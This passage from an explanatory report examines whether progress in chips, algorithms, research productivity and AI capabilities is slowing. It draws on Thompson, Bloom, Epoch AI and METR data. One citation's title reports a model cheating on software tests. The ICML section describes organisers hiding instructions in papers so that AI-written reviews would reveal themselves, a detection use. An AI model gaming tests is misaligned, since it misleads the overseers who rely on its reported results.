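Processor performance per dollar also grew more slowly. Thompson and Svenja Spanuth (2021) report in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that it rose by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies performance per dollar by about 50 and the second roughly doubles it. The true slowdown may have been smaller. These figures rely on an official US price index, and the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel have argued that the index missed much of the improvement after Intel stopped cutting the prices of its older models.

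Making better chips has also become more expensive. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the cost of a leading-edge factory rose 11% a year for 25 years, reaching about $7 billion in 2017. The number of companies with such a factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2016, and one of those four then gave up on the next generation. Chip research also needs ever more people, as the next section explains.

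### Where the progress went

Chipmakers responded to the heat problem by putting several slower processors, called cores, on each chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described this as a consequence of power limits. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, then N cores speed up the program by

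speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, a program with 1% sequential work runs about 39 times as fast on 64 cores as on one, and no number of cores can make it more than 100 times as fast. With 10% sequential work, the limit is ten times.

Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, suit this kind of hardware unusually well because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and those multiplications can run at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that Nvidia and others originally designed for video games, runs at about a third of the clock speed of a general-purpose processor (CPU) but does around 100 times as many calculations per clock tick. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that a GPU ran one image-recognition network at least 35 times as fast as a CPU.

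GPUs and other specialised chips have also gained from lower-precision arithmetic. Scientific programs often store each number in 64 bits (binary digits). Neural networks tolerate rounding errors, so developers can train them with 16-bit numbers and often run them with 8 or 4. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them at once. These gains are limited because a number needs at least one bit.

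The slowdown in CPUs itself encouraged the switch. Designing a specialised chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and in the 1990s that was usually a poor investment. If CPUs improve by 48% a year, a chip that is twice as fast loses its lead in under two years. At 8% a year, the lead lasts nine. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a company would have to make before specialising paid off:

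| Advantage over a CPU | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 100 times as fast | 83,000 | 15,000 |

Some users can't switch to specialized chips. Their programs may not divide into parallel steps, or their market may be too small to pay for a new chip. Thompson and Spanuth place them in a "slow lane" of computing, while users such as AI companies are in a fast lane. A single average rate of progress for computing would hide this difference.

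Energy efficiency shows the same split. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) reports Thompson and Spanuth's analysis of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which found that calculations per watt improved almost five times as fast in machines with specialised chips as in machines with only CPUs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the energy efficiency of the leading AI chips improved by about 40% a year, doubling every two years.

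### Better chips or more chips?

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the computing power of all AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same, even though an AI developer may find it twice as useful. The 49% figure is an underestimate in this respect, but it may be too high in another, because it relies on the manufacturers' peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

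Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because of this gap between chip generations, the trend could have looked like a plateau in June 2024 and an acceleration in 2025. Growth looks steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016. That is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

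Most of the growth in AI computing power has come from buying more chips. Sales in Epoch AI's data add up to about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold rise in spending. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for three quarters of that growth and better performance per dollar for the rest.

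Google's AI chips, called TPUs, show a similar split between better chips and more chips over a much shorter time. According to Epoch AI, TPU shipments by Google's partner Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, and the rest of the increase came from volume.

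AI companies connect these chips in ever larger clusters. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A bigger cluster lets a company train a bigger model, but it does not show that chip technology is advancing faster, because the added computing power comes from using more chips.

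Spending on AI has upset at least one forecast of a slowdown. Thompson and Spanuth extended the trends of the 2010s, when chip sales were growing by about 5% a year, and found that the world could support only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They expected companies to slow the release of new generations before then. In 2025, however, buyers spent nearly $200 billion on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data, compared with $343 billion for the whole chip industry in 2016. AI chip sales now fund factories that demand for personal computers could not have supported. Memory and advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one unit, limited AI-chip production in 2025 more than transistors did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

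### Have classical algorithms slowed?

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and a better one can do more with the same chip. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas algorithms had improved far more than processors, but its main evidence came from a single type of problem. Sherry and Thompson checked the claim more widely in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used 57 textbooks to identify 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the known methods for one problem, and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers.

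They measured how the worst-case number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. One of their examples is the maximum subarray problem, which involves finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the obvious method needed about n³ steps. Researchers cut that to n², then to n log n, and in 1982 to n. For a list of a million numbers, the count fell from a billion billion steps to a million within five years, a far larger improvement than hardware has ever made in so short a time.

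Few families did so well. Just under half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The size of the problem made a large difference to the results:

| Size of input | Improvement of the median family per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

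These are averages over decades and give little idea of the present pace. An algorithm family that improved enormously once, in 1971, and never again still has a high average. When Sherry and Thompson looked at each decade separately, they found that progress had peaked early. In the 1970s, computer scientists founded 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones, and both rates fell in later decades.

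One reason is that some algorithms have little or no room to improve. To find the maximum subarray in a list of n numbers, a program has to look at every number at least once, so no method can take fewer than about n steps, which the 1982 algorithm already achieves. Sorting a list by comparing pairs of items has a similar limit. A list of n items can start in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison has two possible results, so it can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible. A program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million, so a better method could save at most 3% of the comparisons.

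Such a ceiling is much firmer than one that a forecaster fits to a curve, because it has been proved. It is also narrower. The sorting limit applies only to methods that compare items, and a program that sorts whole numbers by counting how often each one occurs can beat it. Researchers can also get around a limit by accepting an approximate answer or solving a slightly different problem that is just as useful. Many of the algorithm families that stalled have no proven limit. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, every known exact method becomes impractically slow as the number of cities grows, but nobody has proved that a fast one is impossible.

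Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods, parallel algorithms and quantum algorithms. Researchers moved into these areas, among others, when the exact problems became harder, so the decline may partly reflect a change of interest. The study is good evidence that progress has slowed in one mature part of computer science, but it cannot show that progress in software as a whole has slowed.

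Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied programs in use instead of theoretical step counts. She collected records from competitions, software companies and scientific reports, and tried to separate gains in software from gains in hardware. The cleanest data came from contests that ran programs from different years on the same machines. In the areas where she could compare the two, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

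The details vary a great deal:

- Programs for Boolean satisfiability, which look for a way to make a set of logical conditions true, became 5–15% faster a year in competitions between 2007 and 2011.
- Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one "stone" (a unit of handicap) a year for three. Hardware probably accounted for around half of the gains in both games.
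- The largest number that anyone had split into its prime factors grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time behind the records rose about ten-thousandfold.
- Physics simulations gained about as much from software as from hardware, in examples that their authors had probably chosen to impress funders.
- Some programs for mixed integer programming, a way of planning things such as production or delivery routes, doubled in speed every year.

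The sixth domain was machine learning, where accuracy on many tasks was improving more and more slowly.

Grace warns that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly. Her data support this, since satisfiability programs seemed to improve much faster in surveys that chose their test problems in retrospect than in the competitions. Her six domains are therefore more likely to overstate typical progress than Sherry and Thompson's 113 algorithm families.

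The two studies also disagree about how steady progress is. Grace found fairly smooth improvement, while Sherry and Thompson found long pauses and sudden leaps. Both can be right, because a working program improves through hundreds of small adjustments that don't change the theoretical step count.

The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that software keeps pace with hardware because faster computers let researchers try out more ideas. If so, the two are not independent sources of progress, and a hardware plateau would eventually slow software too. Hanson's idea also predicts that algorithms for parallel chips should keep improving while those for single processors slow down. It does not explain the decline after the 1970s, though, because single processors were then entering their fastest period of growth.

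### Kurzweil against Allen and Greaves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known theory of how computing could keep accelerating even though each technology levels off. He argues that as each technology's S-curve flattens, the pressure to find a replacement grows until a new technology takes over. He counted five generations of computing hardware since 1900: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He thought the overall curve was getting steeper because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was now doubling every year.

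Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that Kurzweil's law describes the past and gives no guarantee about the future. Their main objection was what they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, so progress in understanding it slows. They thought faster hardware would not be enough for human-level AI, because the software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought.

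Kurzweil answered a week later that the brain is less complicated than it looks. The genome that guides its construction compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. To show that software was advancing too, he cited the example that had impressed the president's council. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

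That example is weak evidence for a general law. Grace thought its author had very likely chosen it because the speed-up was so large. She also reports that algorithms for linear programming, the technique behind the example, improved 3,300-fold up to 2004 and then hardly at all until 2011, when Kurzweil used the example. Sherry and Thompson found that nearly half of algorithm families stalled, which is another reason not to generalise from it.

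The hardware record supports half of Kurzweil's theory. Single-processor speed levelled off, and specialised parallel chips took over for the reason he gave: the slowdown made an alternative worth paying for. *Processor Performance (MIPS)*, a chart from his 2005 book, uses Intel's data on its processors and cites Moore's February 2003 talk, "No Exponential Is Forever". Growth in single-processor speed broke down that same year, but progress in computing continued.

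But the new technology has not produced the steeper curve that Kurzweil expected. CPU performance per dollar grew by 48% a year in the decade to 2004, and AI-chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The two figures come from different measures, so their closeness is partly a coincidence. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Kurzweil reported a doubling time of one year in 2001, and his theory required it to shrink from there. He also expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020. At the end of 2025, the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought less than 2 × 10¹⁴ a second with 8-bit numbers, roughly a sixtieth of what he expected. The hardware record looks like a series of S-curves that add up to steady exponential growth, with no sign of acceleration over the long run.

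Allen and Greaves also have a mixed record. Chipmaking does have something like a complexity brake, as the rising cost of factories shows, but higher spending has so far overcome it. Their argument about software has aged less well. Developers of modern AI did not need a detailed theory of human thought, because they train neural networks on huge amounts of data and let the training process find the solution. For example, Grace quotes an expert's view from 2012 that the error rate for recognising conversational speech was levelling off at 20–50%. The old method had reached a plateau, but by 2016 researchers at Microsoft had used neural networks instead to cut the error rate to about 6% on a standard test of telephone calls.

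### What the split means for AI

Progress in single-processor speed and in exact algorithms for textbook problems has clearly slowed, and some of those algorithms have reached limits that nobody can pass. The number of transistors per chip is still rising, but more slowly than Moore forecast and at a growing cost. AI chips' performance per dollar is still improving at a steady rate, and total AI computing power is growing much faster because companies keep spending more.

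AI timelines that depend on computing power are therefore sensitive to spending. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would rise 1,000-fold in about seven and a half years. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving by 49% a year, the same increase would take a little over 17 years.

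## Does each researcher in computing now achieve less?

By the standard economic measure, each researcher in computing now achieves less. Keeping Moore's law going took roughly 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Critics have raised some good objections to this measure. For AI research the evidence is much weaker, partly because counts of papers are becoming harder to interpret.

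### Growth divided by researchers

The measure comes from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

Suppose 100 researchers improve a technology by 10% a year. If it later takes 200 researchers to achieve the same 10%, research productivity has halved. Many economic models assume that research productivity stays constant, so that a team of fixed size could improve a technology by the same percentage every year for ever. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

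Company accounts usually show how much a firm spends on R&D, but not how many people do the work. The economists therefore divide R&D spending by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. A company that spends $10 million when the average income is $50,000 has 200 effective researchers. If its spending quadruples to $40 million while the average income doubles, it has 400, so its research effort has doubled. This method includes spending on equipment, and it counts a less able researcher as less than one researcher, as long as pay reflects ability.

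The method may exaggerate the growth in effort because more people now go to university. If that has made the average graduate less able, graduate pay has risen more slowly than the pay of a researcher of fixed ability. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations using national income per person instead of graduate pay and got similar results.

### The calculation for chips

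Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors per chip grew at a constant 35% a year from 1971. (This is the continuously compounded rate for a doubling every two years, equivalent to a year-on-year increase of about 41%.) To measure effort, they added up the relevant R&D spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Adjusted for wages, it rose 18-fold by 2014.

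The number of transistors on a chip was still doubling about every two years by then. If research productivity had stayed constant, the number would have been doubling about every six weeks, 18 times as fast, so productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. Productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the period, and each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before.

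The estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of 18 assumes constant growth. Intel's chips fell behind Moore's forecast, so the actual fall was probably larger.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues made similar calculations for several other fields. The crop figures in this table cover only research on better seeds, and the disease figures use the number of published clinical trials as the measure of effort.

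| Field | Period | Research effort, change per year | Research productivity, change per year | Time for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | +6.8% | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | +7.8% | −9.9% | 7 years |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | +7.9% | −7.3% | 9 years |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | +4.5% | −6.1% | 11 years |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | +5.9% | −3.4% | 21 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | +6.0% | −3.5% | 20 years |
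| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | +7.1% | −7.2% | 10 years |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | +9.0% | −10.1% | 7 years |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | +4.3% | −5.3% | 13 years |

The crop results depend on what counts as research. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the fall in research productivity for corn shrinks from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3% a year, the only increase among the paper's main results.

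Research productivity in medicine rose in some periods. For cancer, it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then dropped sharply. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. For new drugs, research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. This is consistent with Ringel and colleagues' finding that drug approvals per dollar have recently improved.

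In the table, chips look about as bad as the other fields, but they also improved far more. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period, while crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculated how much research productivity falls for each 1% that a technology improves. It falls by 0.2% for chips, 3.4% for the US economy and 7.2% for corn seeds. At those rates, doubling the technology lowers research productivity by about 13% for chips, 90% for the economy and more than 99% for corn.

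By this second measure, chip research has the mildest diminishing returns of any field in the study. Its research productivity fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers, probably since better chips were worth the cost.

### Should constant effort give exponential growth?

Under this definition, a 35% improvement counts as the same achievement whether a chip has thousands of transistors or billions. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. Scott Alexander, a blogger quoted on the blog Nintil, argues that people should have expected constant progress from exponentially growing effort all along.

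Estimates of research productivity in chips depend heavily on whether progress is measured by percentage growth or by the number of transistors added. A 35% gain in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a 35% gain in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers in 2014, so productivity measured by transistors added per researcher rose by a factor of around 165,000.

Bloom and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They defend the percentage scale because economists usually think of an idea as raising incomes by a certain percentage, and because living standards have grown exponentially.

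The medical results test this objection, because they don't use percentage growth. American life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line since 1950, so Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved, and for drugs they counted approvals. Research productivity still fell. Corn yields only about doubled, so with gains measured in bushels, research productivity would still have fallen roughly 25-fold. The choice of an exponential scale can explain the result for chips, but not the pattern across fields.

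Another objection is that researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the supply of ideas. Bloom and colleagues reply that correcting for this would make the decline smaller but not reverse it. Even if they halved the growth rate of research effort, which they call an extreme adjustment, research productivity in chips would still have fallen about fourfold.

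### Whose spending counts?

Not all research at semiconductor companies helps fit more transistors onto a chip. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of separating out the relevant spending. Their most conservative version shows an 8-fold fall in research productivity, and their broadest industry-wide version shows a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, mainly because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's R&D in 1971.

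They also warn that missing data from the early years would make research effort seem to grow faster than it did. To reduce this risk, they included companies that have since disappeared or faded, such as Fairchild.

Nintil reworked the data, counting only the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and suppliers of chip-making equipment, because these companies work on making transistors smaller and don't design processors. Their combined R&D spending rose more than 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Adjusting instead for the 55.5% rise in consumer prices gives roughly 10-fold. Nintil concludes that the original result stands. If anything, the new figures are worse, since an 8-fold rise in 20 years is faster than the original 18-fold rise in 43.

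Nintil found one reason to doubt that research productivity has fallen because ideas are harder to find. Intel's R&D spending grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, before adjusting for inflation, and its rival AMD's grew 2.4-fold. Yet on one standard speed test, AMD's best processors improved sixfold between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's improved by only 50%. Some of the industry's decline may therefore come from one large company becoming less efficient. The comparison is unfair to Intel, though, because AMD started from far behind and pays TSMC to manufacture its chips.

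### Are markets the real problem?

An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that researchers still find ideas as easily as before, but that the economy has become worse at using them. For example, if farmers don't buy a better seed, average yields stay flat, and Bloom and colleagues would record a fall in research productivity even though the research succeeded.

The Asterisk article relies mainly on *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), in which the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues linked US company records to patents. The average company's patents per dollar of R&D rose by an estimated 50% after 1977, but the data are too noisy to be sure it rose at all. Breakthrough patents per dollar tripled, where a breakthrough is a patent whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. But the stock market value of the average patent fell. The article takes this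 as a sign that good inventions now bring smaller rewards, and cites other studies in which less productive companies gained market share.

This seriously challenges the results for the whole economy. It also weakens the original study's finding that research productivity was falling at more than 85% of listed companies. That finding relied on growth in sales, staff and stock-market value, which depend on markets as well as ideas.

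This objection is much weaker against the chip result, because transistors per chip is a technical measure and chipmakers had no shortage of customers for denser chips. Patents are also an uncertain measure of ideas. Companies can change how readily they apply for them, and if breakthroughs are identified by new wording that others later adopt, the spread of computer terms could be miscounted as a series of breakthroughs.

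### How fast is AI research growing?

The number of people and papers in AI has grown quickly, though not as quickly as AI's use of computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts AI patents and English-language AI papers in computer science. The longest recent series for a conference covers NeurIPS, one of the largest in the field. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives the number of NeurIPS submissions since 2020.

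| Count | Start | Latest | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | about 102,000 (2013) | about 258,000 (2024) | 9% |
| AI patents granted | 3,866 (2010) | 131,121 (2024) | 29% |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% |

By 2024, growth in the worldwide counts had slowed to 6.3% for papers and 8.2% for patents. Almost three quarters of the new patents came from China. About 62,500 of that year's papers were in repositories such as arXiv, where researchers post work without waiting for a journal or conference to accept it.

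NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) confirms the 2025 figure and reports that the conference accepted 5,290 papers, about a quarter of submissions. Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that another large conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), involved more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026.

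Headcounts are less complete. Stanford HAI lists about 520,000 AI authors and inventors across 21 countries in 2025, including about 220,500 in the United States, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. The list leaves out China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country. Attendance at a group of major AI conferences, including online attendance, reached about 101,000 in 2025.

None of these counts is a good measure of the effort behind frontier models, because the people who write most of the papers don't build the models. Universities produced 68% of AI papers in 2024 and companies 11%. In 2025 companies released 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI considered notable, and universities released one on their own. Companies wrote only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. They have become more secretive about how they train their models, so some of their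 most important research has probably gone unpublished.

Bloom and colleagues would count spending on computing equipment as research effort too. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Much of that capacity serves customers, but if the share used for research has stayed constant, total research effort has grown far faster than the number of researchers.

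The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen at a steady rate. If research effort grew by 18% a year, the rate for NeurIPS submissions, each unit of effort would add roughly 15% fewer points than the year before. Faster growth in effort would make the decline steeper. The same would hold for the time horizon if it doubled at a constant rate. But research productivity can rise for a while when AI progress speeds up, as it seems to have done when reasoning models arrived.

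### Do AI researchers have more to learn?

Benjamin Jones studied American inventors and found signs that newcomers have more and more to learn, which he called the burden of knowledge. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for similar signs in AI papers from 1983 to 2023.

The study covers 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, found through the database Semantic Scholar. Using the same venues throughout reduces the risk that a change in publishing standards would distort the trend. A second group contains 1,422 arXiv papers with more than 15 citations each. The average numbers of co-authors and references per paper rose in both groups, and rose faster in the arXiv group.

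This is weak evidence that ideas are harder to find. Researchers may list more co-authors and references because customs have changed, or because universities expect more publications. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, because the search found only 48 of its older papers. The citation threshold could exaggerate the arXiv trend, because a paper from 2023 had little time to collect more than 15 citations. The recent papers in that group were therefore unusually successful and may have come from unusually large teams.

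One reader commented, without citing figures, that the number of AI papers had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which would suggest that ideas were becoming easier to find. The author replied that the original wording had been too strong and that the results should only slightly strengthen an existing belief in the burden of knowledge. The author added that inventors' teams have grown, which academic customs cannot explain. The reader's comparison would be a better test than team size only if a paper still represented about as much research as it used to.

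### Papers in the age of language models

Bloom and colleagues used publications to measure research effort on cancer and heart disease, which makes sense only if each publication takes a similar amount of work. That has become doubtful, because a language model can write much of a paper. A researcher who wrote twice as many papers from the same experiments would appear to have doubled both effort and output without learning anything more.

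Nobody knows how many AI papers language models have written, but invented references give a lower limit on careless use. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, checked 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. It found at least 100 invented references in 51 papers, about 1% of those checked, including 15 in one paper. The Decoder notes that at least three reviewers had read each of the 51 papers. GPTZero used the results to promote its citation checker, but others can easily verify that a reference is invented. The count excludes anyone who used a language model and then checked the references.

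Language models are also writing reviews, which makes acceptance a less certain sign of a paper's quality. Pangram Labs, another detection company, screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference and classified 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated, according to *Скандал в света на ИИ*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Detection software makes mistakes, so that share is an estimate.

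ICML 2026 has better evidence because its organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, telling any AI that read them to include certain phrases in its review. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the organisers caught about 2% of authors this way, since authors also had to act as reviewers, and rejected the papers those authors had submitted.

The true share was probably much higher. ICML assigned reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help, and chose the policy at random for some of them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help said they had used it in a way the rules forbade. Only 1,486 people answered, so these shares may not be typical of all 17,000 reviewers.

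The same experiment gives some reassurance about which papers get accepted. Dudík reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the more permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. Many people broke the ban, so the two groups differed less in their use of AI than the organisers intended, and the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of AI reviews.

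Conferences have begun to limit AI writing as well. The 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS, for papers that argue for a view, requires human authors to write most of the final text. They may use AI in the research, but in the paper itself they may use it only for copy-editing and similar small changes.

Language models had not caused an obvious surge in the total number of AI papers by 2024. The number grew 6.3% that year, less than the average since 2013, even though ChatGPT had been available since late 2022. The worldwide figures end in 2024, and the strongest evidence that researchers use AI to write papers comes from 2025 and 2026. Paper counts up to about 2022 are therefore a reasonable guide to the growth in research activity, while later increases could reflect more research, faster writing or both.

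### What if research effort stopped growing?

Progress can stay steady while research productivity falls, as long as research effort grows enough to compensate. The chip industry kept up that growth for more than 40 years. But maintaining the same pace of progress for another 43 years would take another 18-fold rise in effort, to about 320 times the 1971 level.

If chip companies had held their research effort at its 2014 level, progress would have continued, but more slowly. Given the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues estimated, the next five doublings would have taken about 2.1, 2.5, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.7 years, or 14 years in total instead of 10. Progress would have kept slowing after that, but would never have stopped unless it hit a physical limit. Holding effort constant would slow progress much more abruptly in a field with returns as poor as those for corn seeds.

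In AI, much of the growth in effort has come from spending on computing, so progress could slow if that spending levelled off, even if the number of researchers and papers kept rising.

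## Are the measured abilities of AI systems rising faster?

AI abilities have risen faster since 2024 than before on the two broadest measures available. These are METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of task a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. Neither measure clearly shows that the pace has kept increasing since then, at least among models that people outside the AI companies can test.

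### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures difficulty by how long skilled people take. The original set of 170 tasks included small programming jobs, and the longest were machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. The time people needed was a good guide to whether models would succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that models at the time almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours.

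METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Ge and colleagues, whose rival forecast comes up below, write the curve as

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

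odds of success = (h/t)^β

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 1. Its odds of success are even on a one-hour task, or 50%. They are 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, or 80%, and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task, or 20%. Its 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. METR knows t and the test results, and looks for the values of h and β that best fit those results.

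A model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour, and it may fail at a ten-minute task that people find easy.

### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. The table adds estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and Claude Mythos Preview, from *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder).

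| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The measured growth rate depends on the starting date. METR (2026) calculated the doubling time from several starting dates when it revised its task set in January, in an update called *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last column is derived from METR's figures.

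| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling times get shorter as the starting date gets later. Continuing acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single increase in pace. If horizons had doubled every 200 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days since, a line fitted from 2023 would give a doubling time somewhere between the two. A better test of continuing acceleration is whether the doubling time has shortened further since January.

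The latest estimates do not show that progress has slowed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from GPT-5's three hours to 40 hours in 13 months takes 3.7 doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is consistent with the reported rate. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January, but the gap is small and the two estimates use different tasks.

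Even so, progress along the steady trend was faster than a well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her central estimate within weeks, and Astra reached about 40 hours four months before the end of the year.

A forecast of a slowdown has not yet come true either. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the fast trend would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Its author credited much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part. The trend had continued as of November 2026, but the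 forecast also covers 2027.

### How far to trust the long horizons

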